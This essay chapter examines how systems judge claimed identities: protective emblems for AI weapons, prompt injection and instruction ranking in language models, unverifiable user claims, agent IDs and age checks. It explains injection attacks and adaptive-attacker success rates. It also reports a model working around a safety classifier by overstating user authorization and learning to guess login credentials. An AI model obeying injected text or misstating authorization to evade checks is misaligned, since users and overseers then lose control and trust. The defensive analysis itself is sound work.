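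Operators may also grow careless if they expect the machine to catch their errors, and a poor safeguard that they trust can easily be worse than none. Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, list complacency and the transfer of responsibility among MinAI's possible consequences. In the earlier example, the machine caught 16 of 20 mistakes. Operators would have to make 100 mistakes, five times as many, before 20 got through and the benefit vanished. If the machine caught only 6 of every 20, 29 mistakes would be enough.

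### Adding independent sources

Devitt and colleagues propose a network, PAUSE, that would combine AI detections with satellite images, beacons, official registers and reports from people nearby, so that a weapon would not rely on the painted sign alone. If a tank carried a red cross, its outline would be inconsistent with the cross, no aid organization would have registered a vehicle there, and satellite images might show other armoured vehicles around it. The network could also help a hospital if somebody made its emblem unreadable, because other sources would still show a hospital at that address.

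Messages would travel by the Whiteflag protocol, an open standard for announcing protected sites, emergencies, dangers and requests such as a ceasefire. It records them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. This can show who sent a message and when, but not whether it is true, so PAUSE also needs a way to judge sources. The team describes one scheme that groups similar sources, so that a hundred reports from one faction don't count as a hundred independent witnesses. Whiteflag had reached level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which means it worked in tests but still needed trials in realistic operations.

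The team also suggests that soldiers could surrender by beacon or text message, as some Iraqi troops might have done in 1991. Their own commanders would have reason to stop them, and the 2020 chapter lists denying combatants such technology as another possible consequence of MinAI.

The benefit of using several markers depends on how many the weapon requires. Suppose a hospital has three markers, each of which works 90 per cent of the time, and a forger has a 20 per cent chance of faking each one.

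| The weapon turns away if it finds | Real hospital spared | Forger spared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one marker | 99.9% | 49% |
| At least two | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% |

Requiring two markers looks like a sensible compromise, but the figures assume that the markers fail independently. A power cut could disable a beacon and a tag together. Someone who steals a real ambulance gets the vehicle, the paint and perhaps the transmitter.

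### Cross-checking ships

Some experimental evidence on sensor fusion comes from civilian shipping. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, used an uncrewed boat off Plymouth to collect camera footage, radar images and the broadcasts in which ships report their identity, position and size. A separate detector searched each source for vessels and gave each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1.

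The system then checked whether another sensor showed the contact, whether the positions were consistent, and whether the size in the broadcast matched the size on radar. Each pass added a fixed amount to the score, and each failure subtracted a fixed amount. With adjustments of 0.3, for example, a false contact that began at 0.7 and failed all three checks would fall to 0. The system passed the revised score to a remote operator and did not delete doubtful contacts.

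The table gives the average error in confidence, where 0 is perfect. For a vessel that does not exist, the error is the confidence the system placed in it.

| Test | Without checks | With checks | Rival defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vessels, no attack | 0.38 | 0.25 | None tested |
| Subtly altered images | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.33 (image compression) |
| Deceptive patches in the camera picture | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 (training on such patches) |
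| One false broadcast or radar contact | 0.71 | 0.00 | None tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 | None tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 | None tested |

The checks helped in every test, including the one without an attack, where they raised the system's confidence in detecting real boats. They worked perfectly against patches because those attacks affected only the camera, and neither of the other sensors showed a matching vessel. The 0.50 result without checks also undercuts the reassuring stop-sign experiment, since these systems were detectors too.

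The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 100 per cent for spoofing, applies only to a single false contact. With three false contacts, the system still had an average confidence of 0.69 in vessels that weren't there. Walter and colleagues point out that extra contacts give the checks more information, which fits the system doing better with five than with three, but not its doing much worse with three than with one. A likelier reason for that decline is that several false contacts can support one another. On altered images, plain compression worked better than cross-checking, though its results varied more and it can erase small, distant boats.

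The method also assumes that radar is hard to fake. To back up a false broadcast from an oil tanker, an attacker would need a radar contact of a tanker's size, and the team reasons that building one would rarely be worth the trouble. That is fair for most mischief at sea but less safe in war, where armies have practised deceiving radar since the 1940s.

The larger difficulty in applying the result to protective signs is that the boat's sensors checked whether a vessel existed. A truck with a false red cross exists, so radar and cameras would both detect it. Only the size check resembles what a weapon would need, because it compares what the marker indicates with what the object looks like, but an ambulance full of fighters would pass that check too.

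### The law on deceiving a machine

Devitt and colleagues want new law against deliberately tricking protective AI. White, Kwik and Velenczei think existing law already covers the worst cases as perfidy. Perfidy requires betraying an adversary's confidence, which a machine doesn't have, so they propose to look at what the machine does. If it holds fire because of a protective signal, it has relied on that signal on its owner's behalf, and anyone who kills people by deliberately exploiting this has committed perfidy. Their reading is better because the alternative would reward armies for building weapons that ignore protective signs.

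Existing law still leaves a gap. Galliott and Scholz call it perfidy when fighters display a red cross merely to avoid attack, but if nobody is killed, hurt or captured, it is only improper use, and the ban on improper use applies only to recognized signs. A pattern that software classifies as a medical convoy and people see as noise is not a recognized sign. If its user only escapes an attack and harms nobody, neither the ban on perfidy nor the ban on improper use clearly applies, so there is a good case for a new rule.

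Proof would be difficult in any case. White and colleagues expect states to claim that a learning system learned the trick by itself, and investigators might need access to the system and its design records to disprove this.

### What the critics object to

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) summarizes the case made by critics of autonomous weapons, who doubt that machines can read the subtle cues that separate a fighter from someone who is trying to surrender or lying unconscious. The ICRC has called on states to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that sparing civilians and the helpless requires contested judgments about conduct, intent and cause, an objection that the recent research on posture does not answer.

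The objection is much weaker when MinAI is on a weapon that a person has aimed. If the software misses a raised hand, the person who raised it is no worse off than without the software, unless the operator was relying on it. In a weapon that finds its own targets, the same mistake can cause a death that no person decided on. An army could cite the safeguard when seeking approval for such a weapon, and it would then need to know how often the software misses people too badly hurt to make any sign.

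## Claimed identities in language models and software agents

A language model in a chat window usually receives only text, whereas a weapon built to detect a red cross has a camera and perhaps a radar. A claim about who somebody is therefore reaches the model in the same form as any evidence for it, and anyone can type "I am a nurse" or "this is the developer".

### One stream of text

A chatbot's model receives much more than the user's question. The developer, the company that built the product, has usually written instructions that the user never sees. These are followed by earlier turns of the conversation and sometimes by emails, files or web pages that the software has fetched. The software joins all of this into one sequence and adds role labels to show where each part came from. The model bases its answer on the whole sequence.

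A role label is quite hard to forge because the platform adds it, and a well-built platform turns any imitation that a user types into ordinary characters. However, the label doesn't reliably determine which text the model obeys. A database program keeps commands and data apart, so it can store a sentence that reads like a command without carrying it out. A language model has no such partition. It has learned from examples that text under the developer's label usually deserves obedience, but also that text which sounds like an instruction usually is one. When outside text imitates a trusted source, the model can therefore follow it because of how it sounds, despite its label.

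Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, defines it as an attack on applications built on top of language models. The application matters because it determines what a misled model can do. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic considers any agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools) exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because one piece of text can be used against every agent that reads it. According to Superalign, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that the problem may never be fully solved inside the model, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

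Role labels also have a binding problem, because a label records who delivered the text, and that person may not have written it. If a tenant pastes in a letter from her landlord, the letter arrives under her label. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages as something the model handles differently from its predecessor.

Even text that a model wrote itself can mislead it. When a task involves more text than a model can take in at once, the software has the model summarize its progress and continue from the summary. Willison recounts that OpenAI caught some of its models in training using these summaries to subvert themselves, without any outsider forging anything.

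### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which proposed teaching models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any in web pages or tool outputs. The team generated training examples that taught the model to follow a lower-ranking instruction when it was compatible with the higher-ranking one, and to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction when the two conflicted.

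A version of GPT-3.5 trained this way resisted attacks much better, including kinds of attack that were not in its training. But it also refused some innocent requests that resembled attacks.

OpenAI built the same idea into its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this idea the chain of command. Each instruction has a level of authority that depends on whether it came from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and the model should favour the instruction with more authority when instructions conflict.

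This kind of ranking takes little effort to use and works on tasks that nobody planned for. But the model has to apply it by judgment, within the same stream of text that an attacker is writing into. Training makes the model less likely to obey outside text, but cannot guarantee that it won't.

### Limiting what outside text can cause

The other approach assumes that outside text will sometimes fool the model, and arranges the software so that little follows. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, presents a system of this type called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to Bob, whose address is in a shared document. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

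1. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: open the document, find Bob's address, send the minutes there.
2. A second model reads the document and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before any step with consequences, the interpreter checks that record against a security policy. The policy might allow the minutes to go only to people who attended the meeting.

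Text in the document cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the document. With its security guarantee in place, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test set for agents, while an undefended system completed 84 per cent.

The guarantee covers what the agent does, but not whether the document is true. If somebody has entered the wrong address for Bob, the second model will extract it, and only a good policy will stop the message. A false sentence in a report will likewise end up in the summary. Someone also has to write the policies, and if the system keeps asking its user for approval, the user will soon approve everything.

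I find the second approach more convincing for irreversible actions, such as payments, because it doesn't depend on the model recognizing a deception. It works less well for open-ended tasks, because an agent that must read a page before deciding what to do next can't write its whole program in advance. OpenAI has moved toward this approach. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI observed in its March 2026 guidance that real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people, and advised developers to limit the damage when a manipulation succeeds.

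Anthropic uses a less strict version in its own products. Software it calls probes inspects a tool's output before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier can block a dangerous action before it runs. An attack has to get past both, but this helps less if the same text tends to fool both, just as a hospital's beacon and tag can fail together if they share a power supply.

### What the robustness figures measure

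The September 2026 system card gives some of the most detailed published results. The figures below are for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced with Fable 5.2.

| Test | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | Scenarios with a success | Attempts that succeeded, extra safeguards on | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 1,804 known attacks | 0.1% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
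| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, attacks written against an older model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The first row comes from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. Its attacks had already worked on a range of models in public competitions. An attacker who makes 15 attempts succeeds 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2 per cent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most of the others.

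The adaptive attackers are programs that refine their attacks through practice. Gray Swan trained and tested both coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios, and allowed 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know their target so well and risk detection each time they try. That is a reasonable defence of the product, but 0.1 per cent is still a poor measure of security, because the gap between it and 57 per cent comes largely from how hard the attackers tried. Like a transponder's record in peacetime exercises, the lower figure doesn't show how well the system would withstand a determined adversary.

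All the successful attacks behind the 57 per cent figure came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for requests related to hacking and passes them to that model. Opus 4.8 received about 64 per cent of the requests in the test and gave way to nearly nine in ten of them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The classifier, itself a safeguard, had sent requests to a model that was worse at resisting the attack. Fable 5.1's result is less impressive than it looks, though, because the classifier had already removed the requests that most resembled hacking, and those may have been the hardest to resist.

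The browsing test also found no failures, in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If the scenarios were a fair sample of real ones, a true failure rate of up to about 2.7 per cent of scenarios would still be consistent with that result. The scenarios used attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the model being tested.

Repeating an attack raises its chance of success less than it would if the attempts were independent. In late 2025 a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Independent attempts would succeed at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38 per cent, and at least once in a hundred with probability 99 per cent. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. Evidently some situations resist repeated attacks while others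 fail early, so the average success rate describes neither kind well.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a computer screen. For Fable 5.1, the more vulnerable task depends on the test. The adaptive attackers succeeded far more often at coding than on the screen, but the fixed set of known attacks worked more often on the screen, succeeding 4.1 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, against 0.3 per cent for coding. The tests changed too much between the two models to show which one resists attacks better when coding, but the lack of successful attacks in the February coding test did not mean that coding agents were safe.

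The benchmark has also changed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model on a version with more scenarios and attacks, and Fable 5.1's 1.0 per cent should be compared with that figure.

Less detail has been published about newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI's figures for direct and indirect attacks. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attempts to overturn the ranking of instructions (one failure in 10,000), but 97.13 per cent of indirect attempts, which arrive in outside content (one failure in 35). OpenAI and Gray Swan used different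 tests, so these numbers aren't a basis for ranking the two companies' models.

A failure rate of one in a thousand is high when an attacker can easily copy the same text to many agents. If the text reached 1,000 agents, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one would obey is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Agents running the same model are hardly independent, so they may all resist, or many may fail at once.

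### Claims that nobody in the conversation can check

When a user says she is a nurse, the role label correctly marks her message as the user's, and only her claim is in doubt. Defences against prompt injection therefore do little about such claims. The September card shows that Fable 5.1 resists injection better than its predecessor, but it also finds that Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5.

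A model can judge the claim "This is the developer" more easily than "I am a nurse". A real developer can easily write in the part of the input reserved for developers, where the model will see the right label, so making the claim in the user's part is good evidence against it. A real nurse has no similar way to support the claim. Honest nurses lack a credential as often as impostors do, so its absence is almost no evidence either way.

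Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It should trust users roughly as much as one would trust an adult stranger, and scrutinize requests to unlock behaviors more than requests to be more careful. In one of the constitution's examples, a user asks about the maximum dose of a medicine. Good evidence that the user is a doctor can justify a fuller answer, but Claude should remember that people also pose as doctors to get around its limits.

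OpenAI's rules start with whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI (2025) asked models to obey users and developers except in categories that call for refusal or extra caution. Most claims about a profession therefore make no difference, because the model would have answered anyway. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

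An unverified profession is one of the things a chain of command can't settle. It can establish that a user ranks below a developer, but not that she is a nurse, because her profession is a fact about her and not an order.

### Why a claim may tighten but not loosen

A request for gentler treatment is as easy to type as a claim that unlocks something. Few people gain by faking such a request, so it is usually sincere, but anyone who wants the thing unlocked has a reason to lie. Premise 4 of the earlier argument, that acting on a marker gives people a reason to fake it, therefore applies to claims that unlock something and hardly at all to requests for gentler treatment.

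Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response to all of them. Because a model cannot treat two identical messages differently, its answer is in effect a policy for everyone who sends that message.

Suppose the developer of a maths tutoring website tells its model to give students hints and teachers full solutions. In the first month, 40 teachers and 10 students send the message "I'm the teacher, please show me the full solution," so four in five senders are honest. More students then learn that the message works, and the next month 360 students send it, along with the same 40 teachers. Only one sender in ten is now a teacher, although the message hasn't changed.

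Let p be the share of senders who are teachers. If turning a teacher away does three times as much harm as giving a student the solution, the model should give it when

3 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 25%.

So the claim was good enough in the first month but isn't in the second. The model can still help by working through a similar problem in full, which gives a teacher most of what she needs and a student something to learn from. It would be better for the website to let teachers sign in through their school. The developer's part of the input can then include the fact that the user is a teacher, which supports the claim from outside the conversation.

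If the same person had written "I'm a student, so please don't show me the answer", the model could have gone along with it. At worst, the claim would have been false and a teacher would have received a hint instead of the answer.

A user's claimed identity can be irrelevant when the stakes are very low or very high. Claude can share a recipe without proof that the user is a cook. The constitution also says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million would misuse them. If expected harm is weighed against expected benefit, declining is right in that case when one misuse does more than about a million times as much harm as one honest request does good.

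Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows the rule applied to a whole product. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, but users cannot get access to it by telling Fable that they work in a laboratory.

### An honest nurse on a night shift

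The rule fails some users who tell the truth about who they are. Suppose a nurse is alone on a night shift at a small care home, and a resident's prescription looks unusual. She truthfully tells a general chatbot that she is a nurse and asks whether the combination can be right for someone with his condition. The model can't confirm that she is a nurse, so it gives the cautious answer it would give anyone and suggests that she ask a pharmacist. She already knows to do that, but the pharmacy is shut.

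More detail from her would help less than it once did. Professional vocabulary used to be weak evidence of a profession because it took years to learn. Now anyone can get it from a language model, much as freelancers on the job platform could have their letters tailored. An account through her employer would help, but a small care home is less likely to have arranged one than a teaching hospital, so honest people without an institution to vouch for them have the most difficulty proving who they are.

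This doesn't refute the rule, because if the model believed every such claim, the mix of people sending them would change, as it did on the tutoring website. But it is a reason to require support for only a few things, and to consider what answering without it would put at risk. Much of what the nurse wants is printed on the leaflet in the medicine's box, so withholding it protects hardly anyone.

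The other half of the rule, that a claim may always make the model more careful, also needs a limit. It works when the person making the claim bears the burden of the extra care. If a web page could make an agent withhold information by calling it sensitive, the burden would fall on the user, and the page's author would control what she learns. That is closer to jamming a friend's transponder than to asking for protection. Extra caution should therefore count as loosening a safeguard when it takes something from someone else.

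### IDs for software agents

Agents increasingly deal with other companies' software and with one another, and each side has to decide what it is talking to. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently because their users have asked for different things or an attacker has hijacked one of them. An ID would contain a unique identifier and some attributes, such as a link to the model's safety documentation or to a record of past incidents.

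They distinguish three ways in which somebody could undermine such an ID.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Changes a genuine ID on its way to the recipient | An encrypted connection |
| ID spoofing | Makes up an ID and attributes it to a real issuer | The issuer's digital signature |
| Instance spoofing | Shows a genuine ID for a different instance | Binding the ID to that instance's own outputs |

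A signature can expose an invented ID but not a copied one. Against copying, Chan and colleagues suggest a defence from a standard for tracing the origin of images, which ties a signed statement to one particular file. If an ID were tied to one message from one agent in the same way, a thief who copied it could not attach it to another message. As with the emblem on a hospital's server, an attacker could still try to get the rightful holder to produce the message.

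Even if all three defences work, the recipient still has to trust the issuer, and the issuer can be wrong. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card. A faultless ID from that period could therefore have led to an out-of-date description.

An agent's ID also stays the same when its behaviour changes. An agent hijacked by a malicious page keeps its identifier, signature and clean record while it follows the attacker's instructions. Chan and colleagues imagine a trusted third party that checks an agent's history for prompt injections and adds a certificate to its ID. They admit that this third party would see everything the user had told the agent. The certificate also covers only the agent's past, and a page the agent reads later may hijack it.

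IDs would be more useful after something has gone wrong. In one scenario, a user has an agent create many others, through several companies, to make fraudulent phone calls. If each new agent's ID names the agent that created it, investigators can follow the links back to the user. The user could break the links by copying the instructions by hand into a fresh session, or by running the agents on his own computers, where no company assigns IDs. A telephone service could then refuse calls from agents without an ID.

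People could also lend their IDs, as adults buy alcohol for teenagers, though a borrower might ruin the lender's reputation. Chan and colleagues worry more about innocent users being blamed for an attacker's actions. If IDs were common and easy to copy, an attacker's agent could pose as somebody else's, and the innocent user might be unable to show that the system was at fault. Chan and colleagues conclude that an ID should never be the only evidence in an investigation.

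### What a missing ID proves

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people. A service might slow down agents without IDs, but should still let them in. When few honest agents have IDs, lacking one is only weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents are honest, a tenth of the honest agents have IDs, and none of the 10 dishonest agents do. Then 891 honest agents and 10 dishonest ones lack IDs, so an agent without an ID has a 1.1 per cent chance of being dishonest, compared with 1 per cent for agents overall.

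Once 99 per cent of about 1,000 honest agents carry IDs, only about 10 honest agents lack them, and an agent without an ID is as likely to be dishonest as honest. Services will then want to block agents without IDs. The honest agents they block will probably belong to people who run their own software, so Chan and colleagues want a service that issues IDs automatically and for free, like the one that gave small websites their security certificates.

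The standards that would make this possible were still fragmented at the start of 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force's Web Bot Auth group was working on signatures that let a website check which operator had sent an automated visitor. These would address forged names, but they would identify the operator, not the instance. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025), from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, argued that existing methods work for an agent serving one person inside one organization but work poorly when agents pass tasks to agents in other organizations. In February 2026 the American standards institute, NIST, asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity and authorization standards to agents.

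Passing tasks along is difficult because an agent's identity doesn't establish what its user has permitted. A travel company may know which agent is calling and still not know whether the agent's user agreed to a non-refundable ticket. Asking the agent would be a poor check. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that in fewer than one in 10,000 completions the model worked around a safety classifier, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Some of the same model's training exercises had also accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and the habit spread to other exercises before Anthropic removed the faulty ones from later training.

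In those cases the agent was the right instance and was working for a real user, but it made a false claim itself. A signature on its ID would not have exposed the false claim. The company selling the ticket needs to get the permission directly from the user, or in a signed form that states the amount and expiry date and that the agent can carry but not alter.

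## Age signals and the protection of minors

Unlike medics, who want an approaching army to see their red cross, many teenagers would rather a chatbot did not know their age. A service that recognizes a minor usually blocks some features, such as violent role play or chat with strangers, which gives minors a reason to pass as adults. Some adults pose as children because it helps them reach children. A service can judge age from a birth date that the user types in, the user's behaviour, a picture of the user's face, or an official document.

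### Birth dates and habits

Anyone asked for their birth date can claim to be older or younger than they are. The main advantage of asking is that honest users give up almost no privacy and nobody is excluded.

ChatGPT accepts a user's claim to be under 18 but checks a claim to be an adult. Teenagers who say at sign-up that they are under 18 get extra safeguards automatically, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If a user claims to be an adult, that claim is only one input to a prediction, along with the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. The prediction can override the stated birth date, and it can change later, so an account that began in the adult version may end up in the teenage one.

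The teenage version of ChatGPT has been a separate product since August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling it out to every user under 18 it could detect. This version limits graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic role play, and content about extreme dieting. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to "a safer experience".

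A teenager who wanted to fool the age prediction would have to keep up an adult's habits, which is harder than typing a false birth date. But the software must study everyone's habits to find the minors, and it sometimes mistakes adults for them. A teacher who spends her afternoons asking about school essays may look like a pupil, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put some adults in teen mode.

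OpenAI has not said how many. The best-known error figure is for minors. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system took minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases* says the 12 per cent came from tests, so the rate in actual use may differ. If it were the same, about 12 million minors a week would get the adult version. Defaulting to safety when in doubt would not help minors the system confidently took for adults.

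Recognizing a user as a minor also does not guarantee protection. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The product refused explicit sexual role play, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no alert reached the parent.

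### Faces

The US standards institute, NIST, tests age-estimation software on photographs of people whose ages it knows. The August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24 in good photographs from immigration offices, the algorithms' average errors ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

With errors that large, a service can't admit everyone who looks 18. Under a rule called Challenge 25, anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age some other way. Even with this seven-year margin, the algorithms misclassified between 1.9 and 52 per cent of 17-year-olds as 25 or over. One of the most accurate, from the company Regula, made this mistake for 2.4 per cent of them on average, but for about 7 per cent of the girls born in East Africa and 0.3 per cent of the boys born there.

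Age estimation software is improving. In NIST's May 2026 update, the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 was 1.7 per cent, and the gaps between demographic groups were shrinking, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

Checking the same face again may not correct a mistaken age estimate. NIST ran age-estimation algorithms on photographs that the artist Noah Kalina took of himself daily over many years. The six algorithms in its original evaluation almost always overestimated his age, typically by about five years. A 15-year-old who looks old for her age could likewise pass as an adult repeatedly.

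These figures also come from people who had little reason to look older. NIST did not test disguises, cosmetics or other attempts to fool the camera.

Face checks require everyone who wants access to show their face to a camera, even if the system doesn't keep a picture. 9to5Mac reported that many parents were extremely unhappy when Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, introduced such checks, although the company said it deleted the video selfies afterwards.

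In Britain's debate over using the technology on asylum seekers, the incentives are the usual ones. Children who have fled alone want officials to recognize them as children, and an adult may gain by passing as one. In Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data*, a spokesperson for a children's refugee group objected that trauma can change how a person looks. If it makes a child look older, officials relying on the software could deny protection to a child who asked for it.

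### Documents and appeals

At a 2024 conference, NIST's Patrick Grother said that facial age estimation was potentially as effective as checking the birth date on an identity document, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. That can only be true for people well above or below the age limit, because a face doesn't show whether someone turned 18 yesterday or will turn 18 tomorrow.

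Identity documents are harder to fake than a typed date of birth, but someone can borrow or steal a genuine one. Persona, the outside company that handles ChatGPT's age checks, therefore compares the photograph on the document with a selfie to check that the document belongs to the person presenting it.

An adult who is placed in ChatGPT's teen mode can appeal through Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age prediction. Once an adult is verified, OpenAI stops predicting their age. This gives the adult more privacy, but the account keeps its adult status if a child takes it over.

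A selfie reveals less than a passport, but it works worst for very young adults, who are the most likely to need it because they are the adults a service is most likely to mistake for minors. If Persona required a face to look 25, Regula's software would reject about 92 per cent of 19-year-olds, who would then need a document.

OpenAI promised in January that adults wrongly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By November it had narrowed that promise to adults whom a new age prediction had moved out of the adult version. They could verify at any time, but whether other adults could depended on their account. An adult who isn't offered verification stays in the teen version unless the prediction changes.

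### Who may chat on Roblox

Roblox told the British regulator Ofcom that since January 2026 every user worldwide has had to complete a facial age check before using chat. The check determines whom a user may talk to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes six age groups: under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20, and 21 and over. Users can chat with their own group and neighbouring ones. Briefly's *Roblox Has Added Facial Age Verification, With Very Mixed Results* gives the example of a 13-year-old, who can talk to people aged 9 to 17, and a 16-year-old, who can talk to people aged 13 to 20.

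Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, said the system could estimate ages between about 5 and 25 to within one or two years. Roblox says independent laboratories have certified Persona's technology, but Persona was not among the developers in NIST's August 2025 results. Even if Kaufman is right, a two-year error can move any user aged 13 to 15 into a different age group. If the software estimates that a 14-year-old is 16, she can still chat with her classmates because the groups overlap, but 20-year-olds can also chat with her.

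Wired's investigation that January found larger mistakes. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Age verification on Roblox using AI is not good* (2026), Roblox's age checks had classified children as adults and adults as children, and players could no longer talk to their friends. Neither Wired nor Roblox gave an error rate, but the platform is so big that even a small one would matter. GamesBeat's *Roblox rolls out facial age checking technology for chat* reported more than 151 million daily users, two-thirds of them over 13. That leaves about 50 million younger children, and misclassifying 1 per cent of them would affect about half a million.

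Some children were recorded as 21 or over because their parents had completed the age check for them, not because the software misestimated a child's age. Roblox acknowledged this, and Briefly's *Roblox's AI-Powered Age Verification Is a Complete Mess* quotes the admission in its summary of the Wired report. The check assigns an age to an account, and that age then applies to whoever uses the account.

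The same weak binding makes accounts worth selling. Wired found sellers on eBay offering accounts verified as belonging to children as young as 9, for as little as $4. eBay removed the listings Wired flagged. MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism* reports that a user on Roblox's developer forum posted a similar advertisement at $4.45 and warned that such accounts would help "bad actors" target a particular group. A $4 price will not deter an adult who wants to reach children. The check may have made these accounts more useful to such an adult, because the platform now confirms a stranger's claim to be nine.

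Kaufman told Wired that the company was happy that tens of millions of users had verified their age. That number doesn't measure how many of the recorded ages are correct or still belong to the person using the account. In August, *Roblox vows to make changes* (Moon, 2026) reported that Australia's online safety regulator had found that adults could still contact children on the platform.

### When in doubt, treat as a minor

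The burden OpenAI's default places on adults depends on how many it restricts for each minor it protects. Suppose a service has 800 users, of whom 100 are minors. Those are roughly ChatGPT's proportions if the Journal's figure is right and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as a January report on LexisNexis said. Suppose too that the service checks every face with Regula's software, nobody tries to fool it, and anyone who looks younger than a set age gets the teenage version. The error rates come from NIST, which counts adults of every age from 18 to 71 equally and gives younger children less weight than older ones.

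| | Must look at least 22 | Must look at least 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors protected | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| Minors missed | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Adults restricted | 48.3 | 88.2 |
| Adults restricted for each minor protected | 0.5 | 0.9 |

At either threshold, the service restricts fewer than one adult for each minor it protects, which seems acceptable for mild restrictions. But raising the threshold from 22 to 25 restricts 40 more adults to protect 1.8 more minors, or about 22 adults for each extra minor. This is worth doing only if failing to protect a minor does more than 22 times as much harm as restricting an adult.

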